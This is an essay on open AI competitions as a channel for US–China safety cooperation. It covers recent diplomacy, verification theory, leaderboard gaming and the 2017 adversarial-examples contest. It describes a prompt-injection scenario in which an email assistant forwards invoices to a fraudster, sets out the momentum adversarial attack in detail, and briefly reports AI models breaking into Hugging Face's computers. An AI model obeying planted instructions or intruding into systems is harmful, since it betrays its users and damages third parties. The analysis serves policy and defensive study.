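# Open Competitions as a Channel for US–China AI Safety Cooperation

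## US–China rivalry over AI and the ways researchers still meet

An open competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest with published rules and scoring that outside teams may enter. Teams attack an AI system, defend one, or test how well one works. Researchers from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have long entered the same contests, often without meeting. Their governments have come to treat AI as a field of economic and military rivalry, though both acknowledge that some of its dangers threaten both countries. Official talks about those dangers began in 2024, lapsed, and resumed in 2026. Competitions are one of several ways the two research communities can still share knowledge about AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm.

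### Benchmarks, red teams, contests and threat models

AI assistants that read and answer a company's email have a known weakness. A stranger can send a message with an instruction buried in the text, such as an order to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the assistant may follow the instruction as if it came from its owner.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For the email assistant, it might consist of 500 messages, each containing a planted instruction, and the score would be the share of messages on which the assistant ignored it. Anyone who has the messages can run the test, but a developer can also train on them and earn a high score that is a poor measure of how the assistant handles new messages. Organisers therefore often keep a hidden test set, which no entrant sees until scoring is over.

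Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A company might hire three people for a week to write new messages, in any language or disguise, until one gets through. A benchmark would give the company a score, while the red team gives it an attack that nobody had thought to test for.

An open competition can make the same exercise public. The organiser puts the assistant online, lets any registered team send it messages, counts the successes and posts a ranking. Entrants often have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see its parameters (the numbers set during training) or how its developer trained it. "Open" means that outside teams can enter, but an open contest can still exclude residents of some countries.

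A threat model describes in detail who could cause which harm with an AI system, by what steps and with what resources. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a fraudster with a few hundred dollars and no access to the company's network. The fraudster sends the accounts department a query with a hidden instruction, receives real invoices in return, and then writes to the company's customers with a new bank account number. With the steps written out, the company can see which one to block. It can also judge whether a benchmark score is good enough. If the assistant follows 5% of planted instructions and the fraudster can send a thousand messages, about 50 would work, which is more than enough for the fraud.

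Threat models are sensitive when the harm they describe is grave. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, might help someone plan a biological or cyber attack, and a detailed description of how that would happen is partly a set of instructions for doing it.

### Four channels and what they might carry

Besides competitions, researchers in the two countries have three ways to exchange such knowledge. They can write joint papers. They can attend Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. Several series of these talks bring Americans and Chinese together to discuss AI. Their institutions can also hold joint testing exercises, in which they agree to examine the same AI system and compare results. Proposals for US–China red-teaming exercises are of this third kind.

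Any of the four might carry some of the following:

- tasks and scores, such as the 500 test messages and each team's results on them;
- methods and code: how the winning attack works, and the program that carries it out;
- reputations and personal contact. Reputational contact is learning who is competent and reliable on the other side by seeing their work and meeting them;
- incident information, for instance word that an AI system has broken into someone else's computers. OpenAI's models did this in the summer of 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, recounts;
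- threat models;
- access to models, from black-box access up to the parameters themselves. Access is easy with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closed models are another matter: Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to its frontier model Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cited in May 2026.

How much information gets through depends on what each side fears. A low-trust channel lets both sides exchange information even if each expects the other to exploit what it learns. How well competitions can do this matters because the official channel has reopened but is still narrow.

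### The official talks, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, traces the nuclear agreement to the Geneva meeting and describes the two years after Geneva as a freeze on direct engagement.

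The freeze ended, at least formally, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China announced the dialogue without giving details of its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the most prominent American voice on the talks, described their purpose fairly narrowly, as keeping powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

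A first session followed in September, during a round of trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, a description that excludes the earlier Geneva talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American limits on the sale of advanced AI chips are among the most contentious issues in the trade relationship, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told reporters that the AI talks did not cover export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). Bessent wanted a common understanding of the risks from runaway AI agents and non-state actors, and expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

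Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the agreement that now governs the official relationship. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, set out its two parts: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" but noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, this was still unexplained, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China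 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting between the two presidents would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. By 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for the November round, EconoTimes found. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and discussed AI, but accounts of what they agreed differ.

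Bessent gave the most specific account of what the presidents agreed. He told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Trump gave a broader account, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together. His exact wording deserves some caution because the quotation comes from a Chinese-language dispatch by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). It also seems at odds with his warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

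*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the official Chinese account, contains neither claim. In it, Xi calls for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the two sides agree to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically. Neither this account nor the Reuters story mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, and it remains unclear whether one took place in November. The firmest result of the month is therefore an oral understanding on military AI, which an American official has described but the Chinese account omits. It extends the 2024 nuclear understanding to a wider class of decisions but does not cover model testing. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

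### Why each side distrusts the other

American officials and legislators complain mainly about theft and cyberattacks. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and called a continued American lead the best defence against them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Legislators are divided over talks, but not along party lines. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks, and so did Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, provided he could see the details.

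Trump himself objects to any restraint on AI. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. A few hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

China objects to being excluded. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against one another, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. But on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

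Chinese scholars, who do not speak for their government, have extended the complaint to safety work. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment and compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of talent. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University objected to the idea of an AI race, arguing that it creates incentives against safety and feeds mistrust. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026, similarly told the UN Security Council that measures taken for safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

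These complaints reinforce each other. An American who fears theft wants to share less and tighten chip controls, and a Chinese official reads those controls as proof that safety talk is a cover for holding China back. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to global competition, and that this makes bold joint action very difficult.

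Personal contact has become risky too, including private visits by researchers to colleagues across the Pacific.

### Contests without an agreement

Even so, the two sides' proposals overlap. Xiao proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, Cai listed evaluation methods and red teaming, and Bessent spoke of practices for testing models before release. All three also want some way to report incidents. None of them proposed access to the other side's models. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, has suggested that cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

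Researchers can exchange some of that information without waiting for a summit. To hold a contest, an organiser needs a set of tasks, a scoring rule and a way to receive entries. A team in Hangzhou can enter on the same terms as a team in Pittsburgh, and officials don't first have to define an "incident" or agree on what to call the technology. Researchers can also share open-weight models without such agreements. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that during the attack on the company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff from using them for defence, and the company defended itself with an openly released model from China.

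Governments can still decide who takes part. Washington can refuse a finalist a visa, put a university on a trade blacklist so that American organisers need a licence to send it controlled technology, or set citizenship rules for prizes it funds. Beijing can stop its citizens from attending. Chinese teams won many of the prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest to hack popular software, but stopped attending in 2018 because the Chinese authorities no longer wanted them to reveal software flaws at events abroad.

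## What rivals can exchange without trusting each other: the theory

The software flaws that hackers reveal at Pwn2Own are useful to attackers, whatever the hackers intended. Some AI safety research has the same drawback, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) tries to identify the areas where it is minimal. The paper covers only the risks of working with a rival and leaves the benefits to later research. All 22 authors worked at Western universities and research institutes, so their conclusions may reflect American and European concerns better than Chinese ones.

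### Four risks and four areas of research

The risks they list are these:

- Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere. A safety technique may also make models more useful, and a country that wanted those gains to itself would regret having shared them.
- It could advance the rival in particular, if the side that is behind picks up knowledge or resources it lacked.
- It could expose secrets outside AI. Researchers who want to estimate what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak.
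- It could give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a concealed way in) in software that the two sides build together.

Bucknall and colleagues then assessed four research areas against the list and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Research on them seldom makes models more capable, and the two sides can limit a check to a question they have agreed on beforehand. The paper's parallel is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on nuclear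 verification in the Joint Verification Experiment. But an inspector counting chips in a data centre also sees how the owner guards the building, and a partner who helps write the checking software could leave a backdoor that lets their side cheat later. Developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find its flaws would make it harder to hide a backdoor.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. The parties write down what they all already know, and nobody needs access to anyone else's systems. The danger is political, as in Cai Cuihong's complaint about compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines. Bucknall and colleagues instead cite Chinese firms and officials pushing through international telecoms standards that suit them, but add that such misuse is the exception.

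Infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software, scores worse because it is adaptable. The chips that run a safety experiment can also train a dangerous model. Software for running tests poses less of this risk, and Britain and Singapore have both released some.

Evaluations are difficult to exchange because they can also help a rival improve its models. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing so are useful in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later added the instruction to some of their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

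Open competitions are mostly a form of evaluation, which is one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. But Bucknall and colleagues draw a distinction between joint benchmarks and joint testing exercises that favours contests. To build a joint benchmark, the two sides write test items together, and each can then run them at home on its own models. In a joint testing exercise, one side's staff may need privileged access to the other side's model and testing systems, and could compromise either. The difficulty also depends on the subject, since testing whether models produce false or biased content needs no state secrets, while testing their skill at cyberattacks may.

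*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a conference with more Chinese participants, is slightly more favorable to evaluations. It drew on comments from more than 100 people from 11 countries, and two of the eight members of the planning committee came from Tsinghua University. It adopts Bucknall and colleagues' idea of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would gain by sharing even with competitors, and compares it to Boeing and Airbus's cooperation on aviation safety. Its examples include risk evaluations, verification and standards. However, the contributors spoke only for themselves, and they also wanted evaluation materials kept secure so that developers could not game them.

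### When checking on a rival endangers it

Bucknall and colleagues rated research into ways of checking, which is different from letting a rival carry out the checks. The history of arms control is discouraging about the latter. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a bargain between two states, one of which could arm in secret. Arms races are expensive, so both states would do better under an agreement not to arm, provided that the other state could detect a violation. But inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. If they see enough, their government may gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement.

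Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches a violation. An agreement that depends on inspections can then hold only if

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

where τ_min is the lowest chance that still deters cheating and τ_max is the highest that the inspected side can safely allow. Suppose cheating stops paying only when inspectors have a 60% chance of catching it, but any access that gives them more than 40% also shows them where to strike. Then there is no agreement to be had, even though both states want one.

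The lower limit rises if a violator could arm quickly or gain a lot from doing so. The limit is also harder to reach if the weapon resembles something civilian, because inspectors then need more intrusive access to be as likely to catch a violation. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) starts from the observation that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. This is a problem for AI, because a chip that trains a chatbot can also train a military system.

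Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors would have had to search his palaces and question the security office that had concealed the programmes and also protected his life. He had reason to fear such access, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

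The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They later proposed giving inspectors access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the missiles the treaty allowed.

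A contest score resembles that sensor in that it reveals one fact about an entry and little else. But no government could use a contest to check that another was keeping a promise, because entrants choose what to enter, and a company's score gives no information about the models it keeps back.

A state can sometimes share safety technology without verifying how its rival uses it. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Drawing on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer*, Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons this transfer was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough for the United States to explain without revealing sensitive information about its weapons. The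 United States also had little need to verify whether the Soviets installed the devices, because it would be safer if they did and would lose very little if they did not.

### When sharing pays

The reasoning behind the locks can be put as a rule of thumb. Let B be the benefit that a side gets from sharing something, L its loss if the rival misuses what it learns, and p the chance that the rival will. Sharing pays when

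B > p × L, or equivalently when p < B / L.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose B is 2. If misuse would cause a loss of 5, sharing is worthwhile as long as the chance of misuse is below 40%. If the loss would be 50, the chance has to be below 4%. Two American officials who disagree about how far to trust China, one putting the chance of misuse at 10% and the other at 30%, should still make the same choice in each case. Both should share when the possible loss is 5 and refuse when it is 50.

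Complete distrust means setting p at 100%, and then sharing is worthwhile only if B is larger than L. A low-trust channel can therefore carry only things whose misuse would do less harm than sharing them does good. Contest rules reduce L by letting a team show how well its method works without revealing the method, though they don't make a rival more honest.

The p in the formula should count only the misuse that sharing makes possible. If the rival could find the same method in a published paper, or would have worked it out within a month, then sharing it adds almost nothing to the danger. That keeps p low for a good deal of academic research, but p is still hard to estimate for anything new. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines whether alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also helps people who intend harm, and concludes that this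 is "a contingent empirical question". It recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of how malicious actors could use the technique. Contest organisers could ask entrants for the same assessment, which would at least give officials something to base their estimates on.

### How a contest takes the place of trust

In a contest to protect the email assistant from planted instructions, for example, the organiser publishes the task, the rules and the scoring formula. It then assembles 1,000 test messages, some with planted instructions and some harmless, and keeps them secret. A team in Hangzhou and a team in Pittsburgh each build a defence at home and submit it by the same deadline. The organiser runs both defences on the same 1,000 messages, counts how many each handled correctly, and publishes the two totals.

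Neither team has to believe anything the other tells it. Hangzhou does not report its own results, so it cannot exaggerate them. Pittsburgh sees only Hangzhou's score and cannot copy its method, unless the rules require winners to publish their code. Neither team can have trained its defence on the test messages, because neither has seen them.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that one defence handles 920 of the 1,000 messages correctly, or 92%. The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be off through the luck of the draw, is

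√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percentage points. The defence's true success rate on messages of this kind is therefore probably between 90% and 94%. The formula needs only the score and the number of messages, so the result is equally reliable whether the defence came from Hangzhou or Pittsburgh.

The formula assumes that the organiser drew the messages at random from the kind that matters. A real fraudster keeps trying until something works rather than sending a random sample, so a score of 92% on a fixed set can overstate a defence's strength. The formula also assumes that the builders learned nothing from the test set during their work. Machine-learning contests often break this second assumption by letting teams submit many times and watch a running ranking.

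In some contests, teams can see the questions but not the answers. A team can change one answer, resubmit, and see from the score whether the change was right. With enough submissions, it can recover much of the answer key and climb the ranking without improving its method. Even honest teams drift in this direction, because they keep the changes that happened to raise their score. As *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains, the entry then depends on the test data, and the usual confidence bounds no longer hold. The 0.9 points in the example would therefore be too optimistic.

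Organisers' traditional remedies are to round the scores and limit the number of submissions. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a ranking algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy and tested it on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, an online competition platform. In essence, it releases a team's new score only when the entry clearly beats the team's previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still extracts too much information from the released scores, and proposes adding noise to them through random resampling.

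*Climbing a shaky ladder* improved the guarantee by adding randomness in another way. With one submission per team, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many test items. With repeated feedback, it takes 1,000 times as many under Blum and Hardt's guarantee and still about 320 times as many under the improved one. A simpler solution, which *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes, is to keep a second test set that nobody can probe and use it only for the final ranking. Rivals should probably insist on this solution, since a team with a government's resources could open as many accounts as it liked.

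The two teams no longer need to trust each other, but both have to trust the organiser, which knows the test messages, holds the entries and computes the scores. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether a state was complying. This would in principle remove the conflict between openness and security, but a state may doubt that the third party is impartial, or may fear that its adversary has infiltrated it, as Iraq had reason to.

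Suppose the organiser secretly passes 200 of the 1,000 messages to a favoured team. A defence that would have scored 920 would, on average, have failed on 16 of those 200. Its builders can correct all 16, raising the score to about 936. That gain of 1.6 percentage points is less than two standard errors, so nobody looking at the ranking could distinguish it from luck.

Technical precautions help somewhat. An organiser can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set before the contest opens and the test set itself afterwards, so that anyone can confirm that the organiser did not swap items after seeing the entries. This does not rule out a leak, and the test set cannot be reused once it is published. The method also won't work for a contest about biological weapons, where nobody should publish the questions.

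The entries need protection too. A team that is afraid of losing its code if it hands it to the organiser could keep it at home and have the organiser send the test messages one by one, but then the team would see the test. Bucknall and colleagues point to early prototypes of secure environments that can run an evaluation while keeping the test data private, which might eventually ease the problem. For now, entrants have to rely heavily on the organiser's reputation. Having people from both countries write the test items, or a third country's institution do the final scoring, would probably reassure entrants more than any fingerprint, though it might not reassure their governments.

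### The four risks for each thing a contest might carry

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate contests as such, but their reasoning extends to them. The ratings below are rough judgements on that basis.

| What passes between the sides | Advances everyone's AI | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and scores | Low | Low, unless the task measures a dangerous ability | Low for bias, high for cyberattack or biology | Low |
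| Methods and code | Medium | Medium, and higher if the rival is behind | Low | Medium: code can contain a backdoor |
| Reputations and contact | Low | Low to medium: each side learns whom to recruit | Medium: people talk | Medium |
| Incident information | Low | Low | High if it includes technical detail | High until someone repairs the flaw |
| Threat models | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Access to models | Low for queries, high for parameters | The same | Depends on what the model knows | Medium for queries, high for parameters |

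Tasks and scores are the natural things for rivals to exchange, and the organiser can keep the exchange safe largely by choosing the right subject. Each side would learn from the email contest how well the other can defend an AI assistant, but not how to attack a power station.

Contact between people is harder to rate because no rule limits what two researchers say to each other in informal conversation. But a competition can provide part of the value of that contact without the researchers meeting. A team that does well on a hidden test shows its competence to people who would have discounted its own claims. A ranking cannot show whether the team is discreet or keeps its word.

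The details that make incident information and threat models useful are usually also the ones that make them dangerous. Sharing only a warning that a model has broken into another company's computers does little harm but doesn't help the other side much. Adding detail raises both B and L, and if L rises faster, the sharing threshold soon resembles the 4% case. A contest makes this worse because its rules and results go to everyone who enters rather than to one chosen counterpart.

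The risk of giving rivals access to a model depends almost entirely on how much of it is already public. A contest built around an open-weight model gives them no access they don't already have. Using a closed model is riskier, even if entrants get only black-box access, because the contest invites thousands of strangers to look for its weaknesses.

### Do safety methods also make models more capable?

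Methods and code are the most disputed items in the table. The standard objection is that an American team that publishes a safety technique may help Chinese developers build a better product, or vice versa. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this can happen, and give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This training can make a model both safer and more capable.

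How common this is has been hard to settle by argument, so Ren, Basart and colleagues measured something close to it in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and used them to compute a single capability score for each model. Among the 26 models trained to follow instructions, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in test scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 100%, and the researchers counted anything under 40% as low.

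Many safety benchmarks turned out to measure mostly general capability. The correlation with capability was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades how well they hold a conversation. Most tests of social bias did not follow this pattern. On one, BBQ Ambiguous, the correlation was −37.3%, so more capable models tended to do worse. The result could also depend on the formula used. Two standard ways of measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% for language models on the same questions.

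The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may well be different for today's models. Ren and colleagues also show only which tests capable models do well on, not whether a technique for doing well on a test makes a model more capable, which is what a government worried about sharing the technique would want to know. An organiser could find out fairly cheaply by giving the assistant a few tests of general ability with and without each winning defence. If the assistant is no better at mathematics or programming with the defence, the objection is weak for that defence.

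The study is more directly useful for contest design. If a benchmark mostly tracks capability, the team with the strongest model wins, and nobody learns much about safety. Giving every team the same model to defend avoids this problem and lets teams compete without revealing their own models.

A different objection is that safety methods give their users more control, whatever the purpose. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that alignment techniques are already used for censorship and manipulation, and maps which techniques suit which uses. A method that reliably stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent could also stop it from discussing a massacre. For an American team considering publishing its code in a contest with Chinese entrants, this may be a more serious worry than a small gain in capability.

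The paper calls for researchers to think harder about who might use their work, not for alignment research to stop. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests looking for safety methods that do not give anyone fine control over a model's behaviour, such as monitoring that limits the damage a misbehaving system can do. Contests could favour tasks that involve such methods. But if censors already have the techniques, as the first paper argues, excluding those techniques from a contest would prevent little further misuse. The case for withholding methods is strongest when they are new and unpublished.

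## Research contests with submitted entries: what passed between the two sides

People who argue for withholding a method from rivals assume that the rivals would pick it up and use it. One contest left records good enough to check this assumption. In 2017, Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised a competition for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three tracks. The team published a paper on its attack the same month and one on its defence two months later.

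The subject was adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that people may not notice but that make a classifier (a program that labels pictures) give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) considered resistance to such images an important part of AI safety because similar weaknesses could one day let attackers take control of much more powerful systems.

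### The 2017 contest on adversarial examples

A researcher who invents a defence and tests it against familiar attacks learns little about the attack that nobody has thought of yet. The organisers wanted independent teams with a reason to break each other's work, so they set up three tracks:

- Non-targeted attack: a program that alters an image so that an unknown classifier gives it any wrong label.
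- Targeted attack: a program that makes the classifier give one particular wrong label, which the organisers choose.
- Defence: a classifier that labels images correctly despite the alterations.

Teams uploaded their programs through Kaggle, and the organisers ran them on 100 of Google's cloud machines without internet access. The teams had 1,000 images to practise on, while the final round used 5,000 that the organisers had kept secret. An attack could change each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The organisers' software picked one of these limits at random for each batch of 100 images and reduced any larger change to that limit. Attack programs could not test their images on the defences first.

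In the final round, every attack met every defence. The score of a non-targeted attack a was

score(a) = (1 / |D|N) × Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

where |D| is the number of defences, N the number of images, Iₖ the k-th image and yₖ its true label. The square bracket is 1 if defence d mislabels the altered image and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the share of all attempts that succeeded. For a targeted attack, the bracket is 1 only if the defence gives the chosen wrong label. A defence earned the share of altered images, across all the attacks, that it labelled correctly.

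The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Tsinghua's defence labelled 95.3% of the altered images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the organisers' best baseline. Its non-targeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time and its targeted attack 40.2%, each at least twice the rate of the organisers' best baseline.

Despite its average score, the winning defence labelled only 11.8% of the images correctly against the attack that worked best on it. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from the defence that finished 24th. That defence was arguably the safest in the contest, since a real attacker would look for whichever attack works. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the scoring formula. An outsider re-scored them with a method resembling PageRank, Google's way of ranking web pages, and a Japanese team moved from fourth place to first.

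### How the momentum method works

The attackers could not see the classifiers they had to fool, so they practised on their own and hoped that the same altered images would work on others. The standard iterative method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the practice classifier's error, nudges each pixel in that direction, and repeats the calculation on the new image. This fools the practice classifier almost every time but often fails on a different one, because the changes tend to exploit the practice classifier's peculiarities.

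Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, gave the method a memory of its earlier steps. Their update rule has two lines:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its true label and J is the practice classifier's error. The gradient ∇J shows how the error responds to each pixel, and dividing it by its total size gives every step equal weight. The running total g starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. The second line moves each pixel up or down by α, depending on the sign of the total. Setting α to ε/T keeps the total change over T steps within the limit ε.

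Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is +3 at the first step, +2 at the second and −1 at the third. The older method brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it. With μ = 1, the team's setting in the contest, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the momentum method brightens the pixel all three times. The brief reversal, which may reflect only a quirk of the practice classifier, doesn't change the direction. If μ is 0, the rule reduces to the older method.

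Dong and colleagues made images to fool a classifier called Inception v3, then tested them on its successor, Inception v4. The older method's images fooled it 22.8% of the time, and the momentum method's did so 48.8% of the time. Classifiers hardened against attack were much more difficult to fool, and on one of them the rate rose only from 4.1% to 7.8%.

For the contest, the team therefore attacked eight classifiers at once, averaging their outputs and applying the rule for ten steps. An image that fools eight classifiers is more likely to fool a ninth. For targeted attacks, however, the team found that its images did not carry over to other classifiers at all. It instead attacked a handful of widely used public classifiers, and the 40.2% score is probably due in large part to defenders having built their entries on the same ones.

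The winning defence cleaned each image before classifying it. The team took 20,000 photographs, altered them with known attacks, and trained a neural network to predict the alteration so that it could be subtracted. To train the network, the team compared what a classifier computed from the cleaned image and from the original, rather than comparing their pixels, because small leftover errors matter only if they change the label. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the final entry, for which the team trained a cleaner for each of four classifiers, on 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the four results.

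### Where the methods went

The Tsinghua team developed its winning attack partly on classifiers from the organisers' side. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), whose authors included Kurakin and Goodfellow, introduced a way to harden a classifier by training it on attacks made against other classifiers. One of the resulting classifiers was a baseline defence in the contest, and the researchers released it publicly after the first round. The Tsinghua team practised on eight classifiers, including this one and two others from the same work.

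The organisers' colleagues then learned of a weakness in the Chinese team's winning defence that its headline score did not reveal. A later version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reported the defence's 11.8% result as evidence that a defence can be very robust on average and still fail badly.

The momentum method spread widely. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review from the Montreal company Element AI, describes it step by step, reports that it transfers between classifiers better than its predecessors, and notes that it won the contest. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks that Goodfellow helped create, includes an implementation. Eight years after the contest, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still listed it among the typical attacks of its kind, which is evidence of the method's longevity but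 not of how widely it spread.

Publication also gave entrants in the next contest a better starting point. *CAAD 2018* (2018) reports that the 2017 teams' solutions all became open source, and that organisers then held a second competition under nearly identical rules so that entrants could improve on those solutions. The paper reviews the best 2017 entries and then describes its team's solutions, which came first in both attack tracks and third in defence.

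This is good evidence that a method crossed from Beijing to North America and that people there understood it well enough to use it, but weaker evidence that the contest was responsible. Dong and colleagues also published an ordinary research paper, which researchers might have read even without the prize. The review's mention of the win suggests that first place helped the method get noticed, but there is no way to test whether it would have spread without the 2017 contest. Citation counts are also an uneven measure of use, because researchers often cite methods they have never tried, and someone who runs the method from a software library may not cite it.

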